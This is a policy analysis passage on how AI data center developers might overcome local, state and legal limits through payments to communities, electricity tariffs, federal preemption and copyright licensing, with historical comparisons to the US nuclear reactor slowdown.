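Suppose a data center would make its developer $100 million a year in profit, while its noise and traffic would do $10 million of harm a year to the neighbors. Any yearly payment between those sums would leave both sides better off than if the project were refused. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain easily will reach such a deal whatever their legal rights, but those rights affect who pays. If the county can refuse the project, the developer has to offer at least $10 million a year. If zoning law already allows the project, the developer doesn't have to offer anything.

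Bargaining can still fail. If the loss falls on 1,000 households and any one of them can stop the project with a lawsuit, each can hold out for most of the developer's profit. Residents may doubt that the developer will keep its promises once the project is built. Some object to things that money can't change, such as the effects of AI itself.

### Electricity customers

Data centers can raise power prices slightly for millions of people. *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) cites an estimate by PJM's market monitor that data centers caused $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges in the last four capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM has about 67 million customers, so the cost averages about $110 a year for each, businesses included. Few people would hire a lawyer over $110, and no developer could negotiate with every customer.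 Regulators have to bargain for them by setting the terms on which large users buy power.

#### Separate tariffs

A tariff for large users mainly protects other customers from paying for equipment that a data center requested and then didn't use. Under GS-5, a new tariff from the Virginia utility Dominion Energy analyzed by the consultancy E3 (2026), the customer signs a 14-year contract and pays for at least 85% of the power line capacity it reserved and 60% of the generating capacity. A campus that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses only 500 still pays for 850 megawatts of lines and 600 of generation. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 38 large-user tariffs since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026.

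Such a tariff does less to protect customers from a higher market price. In a capacity auction, the most expensive plant needed sets the price that every plant receives. Suppose existing customers need 100 gigawatts at $100 per kilowatt, which costs them $10 billion a year. A new 2-gigawatt data center then raises the price to $120. The data center pays its full share, $240 million, but existing customers now pay $12 billion. The extra $2 billion goes to the owners of power plants. The developer could have prevented this by adding 2 gigawatts of new supply when the data center opened.

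#### Company pledges

In March 2026, seven technology companies promised under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) to "build, bring, or buy" the new generation their data centers need and to pay for the equipment that delivers the power. They also promised to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity. Microsoft had made a similar promise in January, saying it would ask utilities to charge it the full cost of serving its data centers and would not seek local property tax breaks.

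By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed the White House pledge. But it isn't binding, and there appears to be no penalty for breaking it (Engadget, *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*). Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, says that companies that signed are opposing a state bill that would make them keep the pledge (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). The Ratepayer Protection Act in Congress would only require state regulators to consider a standard for recovering the cost of grid upgrades.

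#### Whether bills were protected

Most studies of past bills support the companies. EPRI, a research group owned by utilities, linked data center growth to retail rates that were 6% lower on average between 2019 and 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. Higher sales spread the grid's fixed costs over more electricity. Beer and colleagues found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. In a study of Amazon sites in four utility territories, each site paid on average $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. For a utility with a million customers, that is $3.40 per customer. The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, funded the report and reviewed it before publication.

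These results may not hold for the current boom. EPRI's data end in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity. Residential rates rose 6% in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation. Beer and colleagues themselves attribute about half of one steep rise in PJM's capacity price to growth in demand, mostly from data centers. The consulting firm ICF expects growing demand to raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. If the boom ended suddenly, the remaining customers might have to pay for equipment built to serve it.

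Claims about particular deals are hard to check. The White House release *President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (EIN Presswire) credits the pledge with saving a typical Georgia household more than $100 a year. Depp describes a plan by Georgia regulators that would save a typical household about $50, with much of the money coming from large customers' payments. Both figures are projections. The long wait for large gas turbines may also prevent a company from keeping its promise on time.

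### Host communities

The developer of a 1-gigawatt campus could afford to pay its neighbors generously. In the 2026 race for governor of Ohio, the Republican candidate Vivek Ramaswamy promised a moratorium until legislators required data center companies to pay local homeowners' electricity bills and fund property tax relief, according to amerex's *The data center backlash and the economic politics of AI*. If a developer accepted these terms in a county with 50,000 homes, and paid $2,000 a year toward each home's electricity and $3,000 toward its property taxes, it would spend $250 million a year. The table compares this with the costs and revenues given earlier.

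| Yearly figure for a 1-gigawatt site | Amount | $250 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost (Epoch AI) | $8.5 billion | 2.9% |
| Revenue (Cleanview) | $10–12 billion | 2.1–2.5% |
| Revenue minus cost | $1.5–3.5 billion | 7–17% |
| Revenue at the highest rents (SemiAnalysis) | $50 billion | 0.5% |

The developer would earn back the payment in eight or nine days of ordinary revenue. Opening a month earlier would bring in at least $830 million, enough to cover more than three years of payments. If a developer's computing grows fourfold a year, a 2.9% increase in cost would delay the developer by only about a week, by the earlier formula.

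The offer works for a county but not for a large region, because paying 300,000 to 700,000 homes $5,000 each would use up the whole margin at ordinary prices.

#### Places that accepted and places that refused

Communities usually get much less than this. President Trump explained one reason when he told governors and executives in July, "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it." A county that asks for $250 million competes with others that ask for less, though this competition is weaker if few sites have enough power.

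The law also limits what a community can demand. After Saline Township, Michigan, refused the $16 billion Stargate data center, the developer sued. The township had little bargaining power because it risked losing in court. It settled in October 2025 for about $14 million, less than 0.1% of the project's cost, to be spent on fire departments, farmland preservation and community projects.

Tucson, Arizona, had a stronger legal position and turned the money down. In August 2025 its council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a data center that supporters said would produce $250 million in taxes over ten years. Residents objected mainly to its use of water and power. The refusal led the developer to switch to a design that needs little water for cooling, a change many residents wanted. But the developer kept the site, which lies outside the city limits, and the city lost some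 of its control over the project.

Years of tax revenue from data centers did not make residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, willing to accept new ones indefinitely. Data centers now provide more than a third of the county's general revenue, and homeowners' tax rates have fallen. But in 2025 the county's supervisors ended the rule that had let developers build data centers in some areas without a public hearing.

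Payments can also fail to reach the people who bear the costs. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy projects that its agreements to serve Meta's Hyperion campus will benefit customers by $2.65 billion over 20 years. Depp cites a New York Times investigation that found local gains there, but also rising rents. Property tax relief would help homeowners in such a town, but tenants could still pay more in rent.

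#### Pennsylvania's GRID Standards

A state can set minimum terms so that its counties don't underbid one another. Pennsylvania DCED published such terms in May 2026 in *The Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards*. Under these standards, as its data center grows, a developer has to add new generation in the same part of the grid. Clean plants that can run when needed must supply 10% of this new generation in 2027, rising to 32% in 2035. The developer also has to invest at least $250 million, create 200 construction jobs, and within four years create 50 permanent jobs that pay at least 125% of the state's average wage.

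For local residents, the standards require good-faith talks on a community benefit agreement. This is a contract in which a developer makes specific commitments to a community, such as noise limits, help for emergency services and money for local priorities. The standards set no minimum payment.

In return, the state originally offered faster permits and a sales tax exemption on equipment. Without changes, the exemption will cost the state more than $517 million a year by 2030–31, according to *Governor Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development (GRID) Standards* from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office. Taxpayers would therefore fund part of developers' cost of meeting the terms.

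Governor Josh Shapiro changed the bargain in August, after the state Senate refused to vote on the standards. Developers now agree to the standards mainly to avoid a slower permit process. His order removed data centers from the state's fast-track program and created two permit procedures for those that use more than 25 megawatts. If a developer signs a binding agreement to follow the standards, officials review each of its applications as it arrives and can issue some permits while others are pending. If it doesn't sign, officials don't start reviewing until it has local approval and any water permits it needs, and they then issue no permits until they have reviewed all its applications.

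The agreement also makes the developer's promise easier to believe. In March, Spotlight PA (2026) quoted a lawyer for the environmental group PennFuture, who warned that under the voluntary plan developers would get "all the benefits on the front end" and could neglect their commitments later. The state has since published a 33-page template for the agreement (Morgan Lewis, *Governor Shapiro Issues Executive Order Imposing New Requirements for Data Centers*, 2026). Officials will also write the terms into permits where the law allows.

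Both procedures still require local approval before the state issues a permit, so a developer that satisfies the governor can still be turned down at a township meeting. It is too early to tell whether the terms reduce opposition. Only five projects had the permits they needed to begin operating when Shapiro signed the order, according to FOX 29's *Gov. Shapiro signs executive order putting guardrails on Pennsylvania data centers* (2026).

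#### When money makes things worse

An offer of money can increase opposition. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository there. About 51% said yes. When the researchers added yearly compensation to the question, support fell to 25%, and a higher offer changed almost nobody's mind. Some people who would accept a burden as a civic duty apparently refuse to accept it for money. Residents don't feel the same duty to accept a data center, so the effect may be weaker there.

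Local payments also don't address objections to AI itself. A developer could contribute to a public wealth fund, but paying a county would not meet Sanders's demand for federal rules on AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's poll on safety guardrails suggests that opponents who share that demand may still accept a bargain over how companies build AI.

### Authors and publishers

A novelist who refuses to license her book withholds only that book, while a county that refuses a permit can block a whole campus. Developers can therefore buy from willing owners and leave out the rest. The best-known deals have these reported prices:

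| Seller and buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | $20–25 million a year |
| HarperCollins and, reportedly, Microsoft (2024) | $5,000 per book for three years |

The first three deals together cost about $135 million a year, or about 0.4% of what OpenAI spent in 2025. Books could cost far more if developers had to license all of them. At HarperCollins's price, a three-year license would cost $2.4 billion for the 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement and $35 billion, or nearly $12 billion a year, for all 7 million in Anthropic's pirated library. If Anthropic took that $12 billion from a $40 billion annual computing budget, it would fall about three months behind. But Judge Alsup's ruling lets a developer buy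 and scan a printed copy instead, so copyright owners will struggle to charge thousands of dollars per book unless higher courts disagree.

The money doesn't always reach the people who wrote the text. HarperCollins asked authors for permission and gave them half of the $5,000. Reddit keeps the fee for posts its users wrote. When the academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its books and journals in 2024, some scholars complained that nobody had consulted them. A deal with a publisher can prevent a lawsuit and still leave authors opposed to AI.

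Some copyright owners turn the money down. The comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith publicly rejected his $2,500 share for a children's book and joked that he would want enough never to work again. Large companies have been more willing to sell. The New York Times is suing OpenAI while it licenses articles to Amazon, so it objects at least partly to the terms. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio, and Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno, with licenses included in both settlements.

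### Whether payment ends the delay

A payment saves time only if the people who accept it can give the developer what it needs. A county council can grant a permit, but it can't waive its residents' right to sue, as the lawsuits over Virginia's Digital Gateway show. Publishers can settle a claim more reliably because they usually control the rights they license.

A payment that buys permission becomes a fixed cost of doing business, which large developers can bear more easily than small ones. If the average wage in Pennsylvania is $70,000, the 50 permanent jobs required under the GRID Standards cost at least $4.4 million a year. That is about 2% of the yearly cost of a 25-megawatt AI data center but 0.05% for a 1-gigawatt campus. Depp similarly objects that established companies will usually handle such requirements more easily than newcomers.

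Tariffs that charge by the megawatt favor companies with money and firm plans, though they don't favor large sites in the same way. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the power they request for up to 12 years. The queue of projects waiting to connect then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of those that left were probably speculative. The rule was meant to protect household bills, but by removing these projects it could also help a frontier developer connect sooner.

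## Whether higher levels of government can override local, state and court limits

A developer that can't buy off its opponents can ask a higher level of government to overrule them. A state can often overrule a county within days, sometimes without passing a law. The federal government has much more trouble overruling states, which control most of the law on land use, retail electricity and injuries. By December 2026, President Trump had issued several orders meant to remove obstacles to AI, but Congress had passed no law overriding the states' rules.

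### Federal permits and federal land

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and the power plants and lines that serve them. Trump told federal agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review and to speed up permits under air and water pollution laws. The order came out with his AI Action Plan, which *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) describes as a "build, baby, build" approach to infrastructure.

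An executive order can speed up only the decisions that federal officials make, and a campus on private land may need very few of those. The city or county decides on zoning, and a state agency usually issues the air permit. Federal officials could relax the review that applies to gas plants emitting more than 250 tons of a pollutant, but the Clean Air Act lets states keep stricter rules. The order also does not let Trump end New York's pause on state permits.

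Congress could go further. In 1996 it barred local governments from using zoning to shut out mobile phone service, although they still help decide where the towers go. No similar law protects data centers.

Trump also told the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to offer federal land for data centers. The Energy Department chose four sites that month, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, and hoped to have data centers running on its land by the end of 2027. County zoning usually has little force on federal land, but state environmental law can still apply to a private company there. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest. Building on federal land therefore helps developers avoid county restrictions more than state ones. None of the frontier campuses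 described earlier is on federal land, probably because developers can still find willing counties.

### Federal grid rules

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate power lines and wholesale electricity, while states regulate retail sales. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked FERC to take charge of connecting users above 20 megawatts to the interstate grid. In June 2026 FERC took the milder step of ordering six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose better ones. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) says this fell short of what the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". According to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026), one commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators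 failed to act.

Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the proposals that all six grid operators have now filed. PJM, the mid-Atlantic operator, would study new power plants and large users together in a single 12-month process. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. A developer that applied then would get its study results around the end of 2028 and might still have to wait for new lines or transformers.

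Some data centers could connect sooner by agreeing to cut their use when the grid is short of power. The grid operator PJM wants to offer three such services from March 2027. Customers would have to show that they can reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. SPP, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, proposes a service that cuts a data center's grid power to zero whenever the local price exceeds $25 per megawatt-hour. That limit is well below those other operators proposed, so the service would suit a frontier developer only if the developer had its own power for those hours.

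The proposals would also make some connections more expensive. Most operators want large users to commit more money earlier or pay directly for upgrades. New England's operator would also require large users that want guaranteed service to bring new power supply.

Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026) summarizes an argument by consultants Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive that FERC's approach will probably fail. They think the grid operators are neither independent nor disinterested, and that data centers are too new and risky to fit rules written for ordinary utility customers. They expect developers to keep finding ways around the grid.

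FERC has also refused to take over decisions that belong to states. In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large users that did not bring matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* explains that state officials will therefore decide who loses power first in an emergency. A state can choose to cut off data centers first. FERC has even less influence in Texas, where the main grid lies almost entirely outside its authority, so it can't lift the governor's pause on new connections there.

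FERC has more power over interstate gas pipelines, which matter to data center campuses that generate their own electricity. Once FERC approves a pipeline, the builder can take the land it needs, and the Supreme Court held in *PennEast v. New Jersey* (2021) that this includes land owned by a state. A developer could use this power against a refusal like that of New Mexico's land office, if the pipeline counts as interstate and FERC approves it. Approval can take a year or more.

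### Hood County, Texas

Texas cities can zone land, but counties have only the powers that the state constitution or a statute gives them. Developers have noticed this difference. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that almost half of the data centers planned in Texas would be outside city limits, compared with 12% of existing ones.

Hood County, a rural area of 62,000 people southwest of Fort Worth, tried to pause this growth in February 2026. Its commissioners considered a six-month moratorium while the county studied the effects on water, air and electricity. At least four data centers were in early planning there, including Comanche Circle, whose plans called for up to 5 gigawatts. (Its developer later gave a figure of 3 gigawatts for Comanche Circle and two smaller projects together.)

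Eight hours into the meeting, the county attorney revealed a letter from Paul Bettencourt, a Republican state senator from Houston, to Attorney General Ken Paxton. Its subject line was "Illegal County Moratorium on Development", according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Bettencourt argued that counties have no authority to impose moratoriums and asked Paxton to investigate any that tried. The commissioners then voted 3–2 against the pause, The Texas Tribune reported.

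Bettencourt couldn't void a county's decision himself, and he hadn't persuaded a court or the legislature to do so. The letter worked by making a lawsuit seem more likely. Commissioner Dave Eagle called it "just a threat letter to us." The letter may not have decided the vote, since commissioners were already arguing about their powers, but one changed vote would have reversed the result.

Two weeks later the commissioners rejected a second moratorium and asked Paxton whether they had the authority to adopt one, according to KERA News' *Hood County rejects second data center moratorium* (2026). He had not answered by August. Meanwhile, developers sued the county twice, once after it rejected a project's concept plan and once after it postponed a vote on another. Commissioner Kevin Andrews said in KSAT's *Eight data centers threaten to transform this small Texas county* (2026) that he had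 to follow the law and "not get the county sued". KERA News' *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026) reports that the county approved Comanche Circle's concept plan in June.

Hill County's commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium in May, also by three votes to two. A company with contracts to buy more than 800 acres sued in federal court on May 27. It argued that the county had no power to impose the moratorium and owed it compensation for making its purchase rights worthless. The commissioners repealed the measure within ten days and adopted a new approval process. The law firm K&L Gates wrote in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) that the quick repeal supports the company's view of the law. But a small county may give up a case it could win because it can't afford to lose. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University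 of Texas, told The Texas Tribune that Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause was temporary and had a public health purpose. He also said Texas had no good test case.

Cities have a stronger but still uncertain position. San Marcos changed its zoning in June to exclude data centers, and some city officials expect a lawsuit. KERA News' *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (2026) reports that Taylor residents collected more than 1,400 signatures for a temporary ban, but that the council refused to act because state law doesn't allow a city to change its zoning by popular vote. The legislature, which next meets in January 2027, could widen or remove any of these local powers.

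State leaders don't always side with developers. Governor Greg Abbott celebrated Texas as the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025, but by the following summer he was campaigning against data centers near homes. He paused grid connections in August, and in September he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing new permits for data centers until officials had audited planned projects, according to KERA News' *Data centers in Tarrant among those being probed* (2026). Abbott thus gave Hood County residents some of the delay that their own commissioners had thought they couldn't provide.

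### The Justice Department's intervention on copyright

Copyright is federal law, so no state rule prevents a national decision on AI training. The Supreme Court could decide that training is fair use, or Congress could amend the Copyright Act. The president can do neither, but his lawyers can try to persuade the courts.

On September 1, 2026, the Department of Justice filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in the New York cases against OpenAI, which Judge Stein has yet to decide. Government lawyers argue first that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need advanced AI, and that rules making it much harder to develop would help foreign adversaries who don't face them. National security isn't one of the four fair-use factors, so they raise it under the fourth, market harm, because the Supreme Court has said that judges may also weigh the public benefits of copying.

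Their main legal argument is that courts should judge training separately from outputs. A developer copies an article so that a model can learn statistical patterns from it, and the public doesn't see that copy. If the model later reproduces the article, a court can treat that as a separate use. On this view, Judge Chhabria was wrong to count a flood of competing works against training. The department points out that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and argues that under Chhabria's reasoning she would have owed him money whenever she published.

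The comparison is weaker than it looks because Didion was one writer, while a model can help millions of people produce competing text, a difference in scale that concerned Chhabria. Training is also harder to separate from outputs if a model contains long passages it can repeat, as the Munich court found in the GEMA case.

In a footnote, the department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible. It says that compulsory payment would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage "whether or not" it is an "existential threat". The department is therefore describing a competitive handicap rather than a halt, though it doesn't concede that developers could afford to pay. Elsewhere its lawyers warn that only the largest technology companies might have the money for licenses, so the burden would fall mostly on smaller competitors.

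In another footnote, the department argues that a few reproduced articles would not justify an order that cuts off training or threatens massive liability. This argument could matter more to the pace of AI, because Stein could adopt it and limit his order to outputs even if he rejected the fair-use argument.

Judge Stein can also disregard the Justice Department's filing. The law professor Matthew Sag, who agrees with most of it, compares it to a friend-of-the-court brief that needs no permission, and says the judge is "free to ignore it" (Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*). The government is also divided. In a 2025 draft report, the Copyright Office thought training on pirated works to produce competing content was unlikely to be fair use. Trump tried to remove the head of that office soon afterwards, and the Supreme Court has let her stay while she challenges her removal,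 according to Mondaq. The New York Times said the administration was siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against creators, Boston 25 News reported.

The federal government has a stronger power, which it hasn't used, to shield companies from copyright suits. Under a federal statute, if a company copies a work for the United States with official authorization, the owner can seek compensation only from the government and can't stop the company. The department says it doesn't contend that the government authorized any of the copying in the OpenAI cases. Trump could try to use this power to protect a model built under a defense contract, and that might work within weeks, but taxpayers would have to pay the copyright owners. Courts would probably resist extending the protection to a commercial chatbot.

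### Preemption of state AI law

Since 2025 the industry and its allies have tried to override state AI laws through Congress, the White House and a federal agency. The table draws on two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and on Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

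| Attempt | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Block state AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Have the Justice Department challenge state laws; withhold some broadband money | In force, but displaces no law by itself |
| House draft, June 2026 | Preempt state AI laws for three years | Not enacted |
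| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Declare some state laws in conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | Sponsor rewriting it to keep stronger state laws |

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to keep. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it in May with a weaker law before any court had ruled. In Utah, as in Hood County, a threat was enough without a court's help. The White House told the state senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called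 His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

These efforts barely affect the lawsuits that injured people and states have filed. Those suits rest mainly on negligence, product liability, public nuisance and consumer protection laws, which apply to all businesses. The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves generally applicable law. If Congress had passed it in July, the Raines could still have sued OpenAI over their son's death, and California could still have claimed that careless testing was a public nuisance.

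Congress can shield an industry from ordinary injury law. In 2005 it barred most suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products and told courts to dismiss the pending ones. Cities had begun suing the manufacturers about seven years earlier, in 1998. A similar law for AI would end many of the chatbot cases at once, but none of the proposals in the table goes that far.

### Courts, elections and the president's own party

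The Constitution limits what even Congress can do to states. Congress can void a county's ban on data centers, but it can't order county officials to carry out a federal permitting program. It can also attach conditions to federal money, but a state can refuse the money and keep its law.

Politics is the larger obstacle to federal override of state AI laws for now. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to block a bill that would void state AI laws, but short of the 290 votes needed to override a Trump veto. Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, wants it to displace only weaker state laws, but her Republican partner hasn't agreed. Until 2029, each side can probably stop the other from changing federal law, which leaves existing state laws in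 place.

Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said in December that conflicting state requirements burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, answered that a three-year freeze would leave states unable to respond to new dangers. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Defying the White House doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in his party's June primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

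Other Republicans have broken with Trump. Lissner names Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as a leading opponent of data center construction, and counts Senators Hawley, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn among those demanding tougher AI rules. Abbott's reversal matters more than any of these because Texas has some of the largest frontier campuses. Democratic governors don't reliably oppose construction either. Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium, and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan opposes any effort to block data centers, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

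### Which limits are easiest to lift

This table ranks the limits from most to least exposed. The speeds are estimates based on the cases above and assume that someone with the power to override a limit wants to do so.

| Limit | Who can lift it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| County moratorium where counties have few powers | State officials or a court | Days to weeks |
| City zoning ban | State legislature | Months, once it meets |
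| Wait for a grid connection outside Texas | FERC and grid operators, in part | From 2027 for flexible users, later for others |
| Copyright order against training | Appeals courts, the Supreme Court or Congress | Weeks for a stay, years for a final ruling |
| Statewide pause on permits or connections | The state itself, or Congress | At the governor's choice; through Congress, probably not before 2029 |
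| Injury suits under general state law | Congress | Years |

Copyright limits are easier to override than injury law because one Supreme Court decision could settle fair use for the whole country. Each state's highest court makes the final decision on that state's injury law, so no single ruling on negligence could end the chatbot suits. A Supreme Court decision that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write would come close to ending them, but it would do little to protect a developer whose model broke into somebody's computers.

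If a county refuses a frontier AI data center and its state objects, the refusal may last only a few weeks. The federal government poses no comparable threat to a pause ordered by a governor, although the governor can end it as quickly as it began. Officials cannot fix a transformer shortage by overruling another level of government, but the president can use the Defense Production Act to make manufacturers fill certain orders first. If he used it for AI data centers, the leading developers would get their equipment sooner and other buyers would wait longer.

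## What de facto moratoria did to US nuclear power and European GM crops

American utilities ordered no nuclear reactors for about thirty years after 1978, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between October 1998 and May 2004. No law banned either technology. In the Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* (2026), former White House official Alex Pfeiffer blames "hysteric opposition" for the nuclear halt and expects data center moratoria to end the same way. The dates of the reactor orders don't fit his account well.

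### Reactor orders and cancellations

The table adds up yearly figures from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, an official statistical report.

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1969 | 81 | 0 | 17 |
| 1970–1974 | 143 | 16 | 55 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–1990 | 0 | 68 | 112 |
| 1991–2003 | 0 | 3 | 104 |

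Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only 4 in 1975. The Clamshell Alliance, the protest group in Pfeiffer's account, called for a permanent halt to nuclear construction in 1977. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which turned many Americans against nuclear power, came in March 1979. By then utilities had cancelled 53 of the 124 reactors they would eventually abandon, or 43%. Hultman and Koomey (2013) give a similar figure of 40%.

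Slower growth in electricity demand explains the timing better. Demand grew about 7% a year until the oil shock of 1973 and about 3% a year by the late 1970s (Koomey and Hultman 2011, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*). A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts needs a new 1,000-megawatt reactor every 17 months at 7% growth and every 40 months at 3%. Utilities aimed to have 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand required, but in 1975 they had 35% more, and dozens of reactors were still under construction.

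High interest rates also hurt, but they peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, too late to explain the collapse in orders, though they help explain the later cancellations. Koomey and Hultman also blame the industry's haste. Builders started some reactors with as little as 10% of the design finished.

Lawsuits had less effect on reactor orders than one might expect. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that regulators had not properly considered the environmental effects of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), the decision forced regulators to rewrite their rules and affected 88 reactors. Utilities still ordered 80 reactors over the next two years because they expected to need the power.

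### Why reactors became so expensive

Reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build and cost about $1,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. By the late 1970s, similar reactors often took 150 to 200 months, and the most expensive ones finished after Three Mile Island cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest. Pielke takes them from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), a study of 349 reactors in seven countries.

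Pielke argues that most of the increase in reactor costs resulted from policy choices. The number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to half-built plants, so some builders had to tear out and redo finished work. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build.

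Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (2020) that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase in the cost of one standard Westinghouse design from 1976 to 1987. Pielke links this figure to regulation, but the study's evidence is more mixed. A survey at six plants found that craft workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because poor management left them waiting for materials and tools, or for other crews to get out of the way.

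Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. They attribute about 30% of its cost increase to safety staff and procedures that interfered with construction. Safety rules probably caused some of the rest indirectly, for example by changing its design. The building's direct costs were 3% to 4% of the plant's total, so the result may not hold for the whole plant.

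Other countries had much smaller cost increases. France took 65 to 90 months to build each reactor in its main series. South Korea's costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for its first reactor to between $1,800 and $2,100 for the most recent ones in the study. Lovering and colleagues conclude that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, reject this conclusion. They point out that the South Korean figures come from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody has independently audited them. The French figures leave out €10 billion of engineering and other costs. They object mainly to the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest, a large part of a slow project's cost.

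Suppose a builder spends $1 billion on a reactor, spread evenly over construction, and pays 10% interest. If construction takes five years, interest adds about $280 million. If it takes twelve years, interest adds about $870 million, even if the builder uses no more concrete or labor. An opponent can therefore make a reactor unaffordable just by delaying it.

Weak demand was probably the main reason new orders stopped, while regulation contributed heavily to the rising cost of reactors that utilities were already building in 1979. Good management could still limit costs and delays. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the think tank behind the cost study, reports that one of the last reactors of that era, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years and cost $3,100 per kilowatt.

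### Two plants that opponents fought

Local opponents of nuclear power won some fights. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, refused to help plan an evacuation for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which needed an emergency plan to get its license. The federal government eventually gave the plant a full-power license without the county's help, in April 1989. Shoreham shut down two months later because its owner had agreed to give it up in a deal with the state, and it never sold power commercially. Electricity customers paid most of its cost, which was more than $5 billion.

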